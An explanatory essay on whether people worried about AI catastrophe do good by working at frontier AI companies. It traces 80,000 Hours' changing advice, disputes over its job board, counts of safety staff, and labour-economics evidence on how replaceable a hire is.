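# Do Safety-Motivated People Make a Difference by Taking Jobs at Frontier AI Companies?

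## The question and the people it concerns

Some people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe take jobs at the companies developing it. The usual argument for doing so is that somebody has to make these systems safe, and that the systems, the computers they run on and the people who make decisions about them are inside the companies. Critics who share the fear reply that good staff help a company build dangerous systems sooner, and that its safety teams give it an excuse to keep building them.

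The two camps have a common history. In 2021, seven employees left OpenAI, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Five years later, Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies who had helped build it, Nolan reported in Fortune (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether the seven lowered the danger. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy seems to have prompted similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the founders also added a strong competitor to a race that many of them thought risky.

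Most people who face the choice are deciding whether to accept one job offer, not whether to found a company. A particular job can make things safer even if the company as a whole is dangerous. So a person's opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI is relevant to whether they should take the offer, but doesn't settle it.

### The terms

A frontier AI company, also called a "lab", develops the most capable general AI models. A firm that builds a medical assistant on top of OpenAI's model therefore doesn't count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly do, and in August 2024, 80,000 Hours also listed Meta among the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders. These companies differ considerably in how they handle the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, moves Meta up from sixth place overall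 to fourth, and gives failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mistral, the leading European AI company.

A safety-motivated person is someone who takes a job mainly to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI, whatever the job is. The term includes an accountant who joins Anthropic because she thinks it is more careful than its rivals, but not an alignment researcher who came for the salary.

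Capability work mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. One example is redesigning a training run so that the next model learns more from the same computing power. Safety work aims to reduce catastrophic risk, for instance by testing before a model's release whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The two overlap, because a model that reliably does what people want is both safer and easier to sell.

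Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened if they had not. Suppose a company needs a security engineer and has two equally skilled candidates. Either would do equally valuable work, so the counterfactual impact of the one hired is close to zero at that company. It may be negative overall if that person turned down useful work elsewhere. Real candidates are seldom equal, which makes their counterfactual impact harder to estimate.

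### Four kinds of job

The companies' main work is research and engineering that make models more capable. This includes building larger models, improving their design and training algorithms, and getting better data and hardware. 80,000 Hours thinks scaling (training bigger models on more data with more computing power) probably does the most to bring forward what it calls transformative AI. Fine-tuning a finished model or building applications has a smaller direct effect, although good products attract investment that pays for further scaling.

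Some people who worry about human extinction work at frontier AI companies. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, before resigning in September 2026. Coxon's post announcing the resignation drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

Safety research is the second kind. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), and threat modelling (trying to describe in advance how a system could do serious harm).

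Security, evaluation and policy jobs involve less research and more contact with the rest of the company. Security staff protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities. Policy staff write the company's safety framework, its published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also deal with governments, which creates an obvious conflict of interest, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, because they help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors.

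The fourth kind of job is business and support, which includes sales, marketing, product design, fundraising, communications, personnel and operations. These jobs vary widely because the companies have broad ambitions. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the companies' job advertisements and found that OpenAI was hiring for early-stage social products and a platform that matches workers with employers, while Anthropic wanted a manager to create new categories of product. Both companies need the revenue such people help bring in, but could train a stronger model without them.

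On most views of the risk, the same capable, safety-motivated engineer would make matters worse on the pretraining team and better on the security team. In pretraining, she would help build a stronger model sooner, leaving everyone working on safety, inside and outside the company, a little less time. In security, she would help keep that model from being stolen.

A job helps if the work removes more risk than it adds by bringing powerful AI sooner. A security engineer adds little risk, so it is fairly safe to say that the job helps. A salesperson removes almost no risk, so nearly any amount of acceleration makes the job harmful on balance. Safety research can both remove and add a lot of risk, which is why people who agree about almost everything else disagree about whether it helps.

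A salesperson may help reduce risk if their company is much more careful than the others. Its success can help it set standards for the industry, warn credibly of dangers in its own models and press governments for sensible rules. Anyone who believes this should count part of the company's success under *R*, which makes selling its products partly a safety job. 80,000 Hours accepts this reasoning but advises people against such roles unless they have very firm trust in the company's leadership and structures. It guesses that securing powerful systems does good at any company, but that the value of communications work depends on the company.

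In borderline cases, job titles are a poor guide to who contributes to safety. An operations manager who keeps a safety team connected to the rest of the company is in a support role but may do a lot for safety. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones, so someone who applies to work on safety can be hired for something else.

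### How many people work on safety

The newest count across several companies comes from Olson (2026), a Bloomberg column published on 18 March 2026 and titled *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety, or 3.4 per cent.

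Olson called the figure a rough estimate. According to Mentat, the column does not disclose how she counted or what qualified as a safety role. The definition matters because alignment research, attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, policing abusive users and lobbying are very different jobs. Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If the total includes those numbers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together account for the remaining 170 or so.

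Counts of safety staff depend heavily on the definition used. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide did technical safety work full-time and another 500 did non-technical safety work. McAleese's list has 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Olson's count for OpenAI, from six months later, is about thirteen times as high, and the difference in definitions explains much of the gap. McAleese worked from research agendas and published output and included only teams doing technical safety research full-time, which leaves out anyone who spends part of the week on safety or who works on abuse or policy. Because the definitions differ, dividing Olson's 373 by McAleese's 1,100 does not show that a third of the field works at four companies.

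Olson's figure is a share of all employees, including recruiters and salespeople, so safety's share of the research staff must be higher unless most of the 373 are not researchers. The total number of employees is also growing quickly. Anthropic alone had roughly 5,000 by June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, and three days after Olson's column OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its staff within the year. If the four companies grew to 15,000 people and hired nobody for safety, the share would fall to 2.5 per cent. Safety teams can also shrink. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024.

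Headcount is only one measure of effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead sorts the publications of three companies, and concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023. A newcomer judging by recent work might rank it level with a competitor. The method counts a short blog post the same as a year's research, which the analysis acknowledges is a weakness. Computing power may be a better measure, because safety researchers need it for most experiments on large models. When senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned in spring 2024, they complained of a lack of support, and the company had reportedly not given the team the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now recommends that companies report,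 among other things, how they allocate computing power and what share of AI research AI systems do themselves. As that share rises, headcount will become a less accurate measure of where the effort goes.

Olson's count, despite its faults, shows why one person's effect depends so much on the kind of job they take. Adding one person to the 373 safety staff enlarges that group by about 0.27 per cent, while adding one to the other 10,600 or so employees enlarges the rest of the workforce by less than 0.01 per cent. The first proportion is nearly 30 times the second, and much of the case for joining a safety team relies on this difference. But a safety hire does not necessarily do 30 times as much good as another hire does harm, because results may not grow in step with staff, and a small group may be small because there is little it can usefully do.

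### Who recommends what

People who take the risk seriously have reached at least four positions on these jobs. 80,000 Hours is the best-known advocate of joining selectively, which means taking a role aimed at reducing risk if it suits you and avoiding most of the others. Its guide also quotes an anonymous adviser with a more permissive view, that safety-motivated people should join broadly and not rule out capability work. The adviser thinks that one more such person barely speeds up a field that already has so much money, and may learn a great deal there. Others say that safety-motivated people should never join. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns engineers that refusing to do capability work will not keep them from contributing to harm, because most safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" and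 does not address the hard problems. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* extends the objection to safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that they cannot catch up with colleagues who keep making the systems more complex, that their techniques help turn models into products, and that their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them. The fourth position is that people who already hold such jobs should quit now.

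Coxon did quit, in September 2026, over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to the risk surged in the following days. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that leading researchers at the frontier companies had instead begun a revolt from within. Staying to press for change fits the selective and permissive positions equally well, and it only makes sense if employees have some power over what their company does.

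Part of the disagreement is about values, for instance whether it is ever right to help build something dangerous in order to make it less so. Much of it, though, turns on how large several separate effects are:

- Someone else may take the job if a candidate declines, and may do it better or worse.
- One more researcher may bring powerful AI forward, by an amount that depends on how far progress is limited by talent and how far by computing power.
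- Safety research may itself make models more capable or more profitable.
- An insider may be able to do research that an outsider cannot, which has to be set against the opportunity cost, the value of the best thing the person would have done instead.
- Staff may change what a company decides to build, test or release.
- The company may change its staff, through money, friendships and legal agreements, and those who leave may achieve something by going.

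## How advice on taking these jobs has changed

Before June 2023, 80,000 Hours had no separate guide to working at a frontier AI company. Its advice was spread across its career reviews, which usually treated a lab job as a good step. *Should you work at a leading AI company?* (2023), its first such guide, refers to earlier reviews of technical safety research, AI governance, information security, software engineering, data collection and non-technical jobs at the labs. In May 2023, a critic complained to the staff that the 80,000 Hours job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about either company's part in the race to build larger models.

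### The survey of 11 experts

80,000 Hours knew that people it respected disagreed about whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. For *Anonymous advice*, which fed into the 2023 guide, it put the question to the 22 people it thought best informed. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers almost unedited and without names. The answers show which positions informed people held, but not how common each one was, because 80,000 Hours approached people it knew to have a range of views and half of them didn't reply.

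One expert's rule of thumb was "don't advance capabilities" or, for anyone who must, to do it in private. The expert argued that some alignment problems will take years to solve even with artificial general intelligence (AGI) available to study. The expert's illustration supposed that a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 with it, and that humanity would survive for five years after inventing AGI. If progress adds up, those five years complete half the work. The other half takes ten years without AGI, so research has to start at least ten years before AGI arrives, and each year that AGI is brought forward loses a twentieth of the work needed. The argument is much weaker if little useful work can start until powerful systems exist, a view the expert considered "not entirely wrong".

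Another expert objected most to openness. This expert thought it unacceptable to publish new techniques, release code or make AI look profitable while nobody had a plan for surviving AGI, because all three draw more people into the field. The expert still accepted taking a job in AI at a company that keeps its research closed and stays behind the frontier. A colleague on the strict side argued that a few of the best researchers account for so much of the progress that a very talented person who chooses safety over capability work helps both by advancing alignment and by not advancing the systems that need it.

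One of the more permissive experts thought that the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible and makes up much of 80,000 Hours' audience, worried too much about speeding up AI progress, because the harm one engineer does this way is usually small and strengthening an organisation's safety research could easily outweigh it. The adviser who favours joining broadly compared one newcomer with the 6,000 authors at a big conference. This adviser also predicted that several topics that looked like capability work, such as continuous learning, would come to count as part of safety, much as interpretability, once at the edge of the field, had done.

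One expert proposed an unusual test, based on the view that survival depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with each other in good faith and keep reckless newcomers out. In this view, a capability job at a large lab is worthwhile if the employee improves those relations enough. A 1 per cent reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it would be enough, while a 0.1 per cent reduction might be too little. It is hard to see how an employee could measure either. The expert advised anyone who can't judge such things to stay out of capability research altogether, which probably rules out most applicants.

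The other answers depended more on the job. One expert encouraged people early in their careers to take technical jobs at a lab, because junior staff learn a lot and contribute little to capabilities. The same expert warned against jobs in fundraising and publicity, which help the whole company and teach few skills that a safety organisation can use. Another expert approved of taking capabilities jobs to learn, provided the person kept up friendships with people who worry about AI risk. That expert also thought joining to lobby for safety made sense in a very senior job but not in a junior one.

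The most detailed answer singled out "AGI-bottleneck" work, mainly more efficient ways to train large models that have a broad understanding of the world. Its author would avoid such work unless it clearly benefited alignment or had careful safeguards, and told students not to worry about their projects. 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide warns against nearly the same kinds of work.

By a rough count, four of the eleven opposed capability work by default. The other seven accepted at least some of it, on conditions that ranged from easy to nearly impossible to meet.

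### The 2023 guide and the 2024 rewrite

In the June 2023 guide, written by Benjamin Hilton, 80,000 Hours thought that for people early in their careers, the biggest effect of a lab job was probably career capital, not any direct good or harm. It thought broadly advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful, but that many capability jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and could help. It was unsure whether taking a job that advances capabilities was morally permissible, but guessed that it was sometimes right to recommend one.

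When 80,000 Hours posted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared the question to asking whether to work for an oil company, and also imagined someone joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had estimated a 10 per cent chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hilton replied that nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases are broadly harmful, whereas a careful AI company could substantially reduce the risk of extinction. The reader answered that the companies should have to show that this is possible, because their technology looked uncontrollable. The two disagreed mainly about whether a frontier AI company can avoid being harmful.

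Another objection was that, even if Hilton's premise is right, sending safety-minded people to several competing companies may strengthen every side in a race 80,000 Hours wants to slow. Hilton, though, thought it reasonable for many engineers to join a lab to build technical skills. The usual plan is for the engineer to also push the company toward safer decisions, and he was more doubtful about that part.

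In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the guide because the events of the past year, most of them involving OpenAI, had made it more worried. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in autumn 2023 for alleged dishonesty, but employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. During the struggle, he seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission would not have bound them. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team after the resignations from it in spring 2024. Agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company also caused a public outcry. The rewritten guide came out in August 2024.

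| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem reasonably inclined towards safety | The same three have safety policies and teams, but OpenAI's conduct raises concerns; Meta does not publicly prioritise safety |
| Jobs to consider | Safety research, internal safety policy, information security; many junior capability jobs may be fine | Safety research, some governance work, safety frameworks, information security |
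| Jobs to avoid without great trust in the company | More efficient training of very large models; marketing, commercialisation, fundraising | Research and engineering for more powerful models; product, design, sales, communications, personnel, operations and other business jobs |
| First drawback listed | Getting in can be extremely competitive | The work may contribute to AI that could cause extreme harm |

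The jobs at the top of 80,000 Hours' list hardly changed, but its default advice on other jobs did. In 2023, it advised readers against a few kinds of capability and business work. By 2024, it thought that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably accelerate progress, and it said that avoiding jobs where this is a primary effect was a "pretty reasonable" rule of thumb. It also rejected the justification that someone else would do the work anyway.

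80,000 Hours became less hopeful about influence, too. Its 2023 guide listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security among the main attractions of these jobs. A year later, it advised that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It also gave readers more help in choosing an employer. It told them to look for expensive commitments, which are harder to fake than public statements, and referred them to AI Lab Watch, a site that scores the companies on safety. At the time, the site ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, ahead of Google DeepMind.

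Both versions still end with the recommendation "it's complicated", because 80,000 Hours continued to believe that a responsible company at the frontier could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe and that an irresponsible one could cause it. Those beliefs rule out a single answer for every job and every company. 80,000 Hours also didn't rule out doing harm as part of a plan to do more good, although it was wary of that argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. This position is coherent, but "it's complicated" is a poor summary of advice that had become much more discouraging about most of the jobs on offer.

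### The dispute over the job board

The people running a job board have to list a job or leave it out, so they have less room to say "it's complicated". In February 2024, Hilton still defended listing lab jobs outside safety, arguing that they could be the best next step for some readers. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July, forum user Raemon (2024) asked for the removal of every OpenAI job, even those in safety and security.

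Raemon argued against advertising jobs at OpenAI, citing its broken promise of computing power, the agreements that silenced former staff, and former board member Helen Toner's account of how Altman had misled the board. Former employees had warned that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. Raemon accepted that some individuals might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and a plan for dealing with the company's culture, and that a job board was a bad way to find such people. If OpenAI wanted good security staff, Raemon argued, it could recruit them itself. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though with less confidence.

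Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed with much of the criticism of OpenAI but kept listing some of its jobs. He had lost confidence that the company would prioritise safety, and since the previous month's news he had restricted its listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that the board's purpose was to help people find useful jobs, including at organisations whose mission he disagreed with, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer.

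Raemon doubted that 80,000 Hours could tell which jobs were useful. OpenAI might describe capability work as alignment, and Raemon put the chance that one listed alignment job was really capability work at 60 per cent. Barnes judged jobs largely by team and did not expect the teams' descriptions of themselves to be outright lies. He would change his mind if a team's published research didn't match its description. This test is sensible but slow, since someone who joins because of the description may have been there for a year before the research comes out.

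Other critics thought that readers would take a listing as approval whatever the disclaimer said. One asked who would do good work at OpenAI *because of* the listing. OpenAI was the most publicised AI company, the critic argued, so anyone who needed a job board to discover it was unlikely to improve it, while somebody hesitating over an application might take the listing as encouragement. This is the right question, but the answer is somewhat better for the board than the critic supposed, because a good security engineer may know all about OpenAI without knowing that its security team is hiring, or that people worried about catastrophe think the job matters.

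Barnes changed the wording of the disclaimers but kept the listings, which Raemon's side had wanted removed. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the board's page for the company, listed 30 open jobs in safety, policy and security. Above them, 80,000 Hours said that it had concerns about OpenAI's record and did "not recommend almost any roles" there, but that safety and security work could be extremely important if OpenAI builds AGI within a decade. 80,000 Hours was now telling applicants much of what Raemon's side had wanted them to hear.

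### From 2025 to the resignations of 2026

In 2025, 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus. In September 2026, its collection of advice, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, listed nine AI career paths, including technical research, security, advocacy and grantmaking. A person can follow most of these paths without joining a frontier company.

By then, 80,000 Hours was also sceptical of safety jobs. In *Anthropic*, its job board's entry on the company, it warns that the frontier companies are speeding toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this is "gambling with our future". It says people should take a safety job at such a company only if they have a confident case that it will improve safety more than their other options, and have tested that case on others. In 2024, 80,000 Hours had thought some of these jobs were probably among the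 most valuable anywhere for people who suited them.

The warning resembles the language of Jacob Coxon's resignation, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But the warning is undated and may be older, so it isn't good evidence that the resignations of September and October 2026 changed 80,000 Hours' view. In early September, the main guide's recommendation was still "it's complicated".

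People who already work at the companies get different advice. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a companion to a 2026 video about OpenAI, tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", presumably because AI systems could take over more of the research and leave employees with less bargaining power. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, once its governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the influential report *AI 2027*. Two of the three examples are of people who left, so the advice includes leaving as well as staying to argue.

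### Advice from others

Holden Karnofsky makes an optimistic case for working inside frontier AI companies in an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours' podcast. He thinks that Anthropic is managing to prioritise safety while racing to win. He also thinks its staff can find safety measures undemanding enough that other companies will adopt them, and that this would help even if only some companies did. He rejects the common belief that the companies all wish they could slow down and feel forced to race.

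Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He explained his reasons, and his views on safety-focused people working at AI companies in general, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). 80,000 Hours now includes the essay in its recommended reading on whether to take such jobs.

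On the other side, the essay addressed to promising software engineers is stricter than 80,000 Hours has ever been, because it advises against the safety jobs too. Benton (2026), who had held one of those jobs, came to a related view. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* describes Benton's move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton argues that competition pushes all frontier companies to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm them too much.

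Benton argues that competition forces even well-meaning AI companies to cut corners, and Karnofsky doubts it. If Benton is right, choosing the most careful employer achieves less than 80,000 Hours has hoped. Events in September 2026 fit Benton's account somewhat better. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. Their companies keep racing anyway, which suggests that competition is forcing them to, unless the executives didn't mean what they said.

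On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, and told them he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. His account gives people at these companies a reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, but it doesn't show that a particular safety job is useless.

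The advisers have also come under suspicion. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued on 19 November that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The movement does have ties to these companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a job at Anthropic studying recursive self-improvement, with a salary of $350,000 to $850,000, as a route to "direct high impact".

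But 80,000 Hours' advice has become more hostile to the companies as Anthropic has grown richer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if these ties determined it. Williams could more fairly criticize 80,000 Hours for helping the companies recruit while condemning them. It warns that they are gambling with everyone's future on the same page where it lists 38 vacancies at Anthropic.

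## Who takes the job if a candidate declines

If someone turns down one of those jobs at Anthropic, the company will probably offer it to the next person on its list. Replaceability is the degree to which that person would do the same work. People use the idea to argue that taking a capability job does little harm, because somebody else would do it anyway, and that taking a safety job does little good for the same reason. Either argument can be right, depending on what the next person would do in the job and what they would do without it.

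### The effect of taking one post

Write v(person, job) for the value of what a person does in a job, counting harm as negative, and suppose that the company will fill the post whatever happens. If you accept, you do this job and your replacement does some other job. If you decline, the replacement does this job and you do your other one. Subtracting the second outcome from the first gives your impact:

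v(you, this job) + v(replacement, their other job) − v(replacement, this job) − v(you, your other job)

Suppose an alignment researcher has offers from Anthropic and a nonprofit. Her work would be worth 10 points a year at Anthropic and 5 at the nonprofit. Anthropic's second choice would do work worth 8 points there, and would otherwise take a university job worth 2. Together, the two would produce 12 points a year if she joined Anthropic (10 + 2) and 13 if she declined (5 + 8), so her impact from joining is −1. The world is slightly better off if she declines, even though she is the better researcher, because the Anthropic job adds 6 points to what the second choice achieves and only 5 to what she does.

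If Anthropic would have left the post empty, the second choice works at the university either way, so his terms cancel and her impact is 10 − 5 = 5. Most cases are in between. If the company would fill the post with probability *p*, her impact is 5 − 6*p*, and she should join unless *p* is above five-sixths. She can get some idea of *p* by asking the company what it would do if she said no.

The formula also leaves out the further job changes that her decision causes. If she joins Anthropic, the nonprofit will look for someone else, and the second choice may take the university job from a third person. Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls this the Iteration Effect in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If the nonprofit finds someone who does work worth 4 points and would otherwise have done nothing useful, it loses 1 point instead of 5 when she leaves, and her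 impact rises from −1 to 3. Nobody can trace all of these changes, but a candidate can usually make a decent guess about the first one or two.

### How much better the first choice is

An offer is evidence that the company thinks you are the best applicant, but interviews and tests only partly predict how well people will work. Suppose 100 people apply, their assessment scores and abilities are both normally distributed, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. On average, the top score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the second is 2.15. Because the correlation is 0.5, expected ability is half as far above the mean as the score, which gives 1.25 for the first choice and 1.07 for the second, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations.

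The first-choice candidate has a small advantage over the second. The second choice would be the better worker about 44 per cent of the time. Even if each standard deviation of ability doubled a researcher's output, the first choice would produce only about 13 per cent more.

If ability is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best and second-best of ten applicants is about 0.54 standard deviations, and it shrinks as the field grows. So a candidate who beats a large field has less reason to think that she is much better than the runner-up. But only applicants who could do the job count. If a thousand people apply to protect a company's model weights and only three have ever defended a network against a foreign intelligence service, she is competing with two people, not 999. Research ability may also be more unequal than a normal distribution allows, in which case the very best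 candidates are harder to replace than this example suggests.

### When the number of jobs can change

A good extra candidate can also lead companies to hire more people, although this section has so far assumed that the company has one post to fill. Economists estimate the size of this effect with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. Let εD be the elasticity of employers' demand for workers with respect to pay, and εS the elasticity of supply, which measures how readily people enter or leave this kind of work as pay changes.

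Suppose *L* people work in the field and one more becomes willing to. This raises supply by a fraction 1/*L* and pushes pay down slightly. If pay changes by a fraction *x*, employers change their staff by −εD*x*, and the other workers change their supply by εS*x*. Pay settles where the two sides match:

−εD*x* = 1/*L* + εS*x*

Solving for *x* and multiplying the change in employment by *L* gives the number of jobs that one more willing worker adds:

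εD / (εD + εS)

If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 0.5, each newcomer adds two-thirds of a worker (0.67) to the field on average, because slightly lower pay keeps out a third of another worker. If the elasticities are equal, each newcomer adds half a worker. If the number of posts is fixed, demand elasticity is zero and the newcomer only displaces somebody. According to the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, the economists David Card and Giovanni Peri make this point about top universities, where the number of posts is fairly fixed.

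80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* argues that if a thousand extra workers would change how many people an industry employs, each has on average a thousandth of that effect, even if most have none. This holds even though no company recalculates its salaries because one person applied. The article's guess is that one more entrant adds almost nothing in licensed professions with fixed numbers; less than half a job in banking or consultancy, where people can easily move to other industries; and between half a job and a whole one in charities, where staff badly want that particular work.

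As with charity jobs, many applicants for safety jobs care about the work itself and would stay in the field if pay fell a little, so εS is low. But a safety team with a budget for ten people will hire ten, however many good candidates it sees. Capability engineers have many other well-paid options, which raises εS and reduces the effect of one more engineer. Their employers may be far more willing to add staff, though, as the companies' high pay and fast hiring suggest.

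A company with thousands of applicants can still run out of people it wants to hire, so a candidate who declines may not be replaced. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires everyone good enough instead of filling a quota. At such a firm, each new employee adds a whole worker without taking anyone's place. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that firms can become choosier as more good people enter finance, and he expected the long-run effect to be much closer to what supply and demand would predict. His reply is convincing for a mature industry, but a company trying to double its staff within a year may keep its hiring bar where it is and take everyone who clears it.

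### What happens when a worker disappears

The best evidence on replacement comes from outside AI, from cases where chance deprived an employer of someone it wanted. The case most like a candidate declining a job is a company losing a visa lottery. The H-1B visa lets American companies hire foreign graduates for specialist jobs, and in several years applications exceeded the annual limit, so the government selected among them at random. Companies that lost had usually chosen a particular person, whom they then couldn't hire.

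Two studies of these lotteries disagree. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) found that winning one more visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the firm. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) found that one more win raised a firm's employment by 0.83 workers for at least five years. Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each win, and larger firms grew by much less.

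The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) compares the methods of two studies of the visa lottery. Doran and colleagues studied about 2,750 employers, which were larger than usual and had mostly obtained other H-1B visas in the same year. Mahajan and colleagues studied about 20,000, but had to infer from other paperwork which companies had lost the lottery, because the government hadn't kept the records. They repeated their analysis on the 2020 lotteries, for which they had the actual applications, and again found that winning companies grew.

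For someone considering a skilled job, 0.83 is too high anyway, because most of those extra workers had no degree. Each win added only about 0.3 foreign-born graduates and 0.1 American-born ones, and the second number is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some lottery winners may never have started work, but the most likely explanation is that companies that lost their chosen graduate often found another. Frontier AI companies are large, which suggests that they would replace people easily. But they also pay very well, and high-paying firms grew more than average after a win.

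Studies of worker deaths give a different kind of evidence, because the people lost already knew the job. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) uses German social security records to study about 34,000 workers under 65 who died after five years without a hospital stay or long sick leave. It matches each worker's firm to a similar one where nobody died that year and compares the two over time.

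At the first yearly count after a death, on average about six months later, firms had 0.34 fewer workers than their matched comparison firms. Some of the workers who died would have left by then anyway, so each death had reduced the workforce by an average of only 0.87 workers before any replacement hiring. The firms had therefore made up about 60 per cent of the loss. A year later the gap was 0.12 workers, and after that it was too small to detect. Firms hired an average of 0.40 extra people in the first year and 0.23 in the second, and the extra hires were older and more experienced than the firms' usual recruits.

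So the firms did fill the posts, but they raised the pay of the remaining staff to keep them. From this and other responses, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 per cent of a year's salary. Estimates from surveys of hiring and training costs are usually about a month's pay. A candidate who declines should cost the employer much less than an employee who dies, because the candidate takes no knowledge of the company with her. Jäger and colleagues' estimate is a better guide to what a company loses when an experienced employee resigns.

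The firms had 3 to 30 full-time employees, and the typical worker who died was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship. The records contain no usable data on revenue or productivity, so they can show that somebody filled the post but not how well that person did the job, which matters more in research.

Studies of scientists who died give more direct evidence on whether people are replaced. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent researchers and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Other scientists might still make up for the loss to the field, even if nobody fully replaces a star for her collaborators.

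In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to research after the deaths of 452 leading life scientists between 1975 and 2003. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify the small subfields where each scientist had worked, and compared these with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a star died, collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, and by the fifth year the increase fully offset the decrease. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive.

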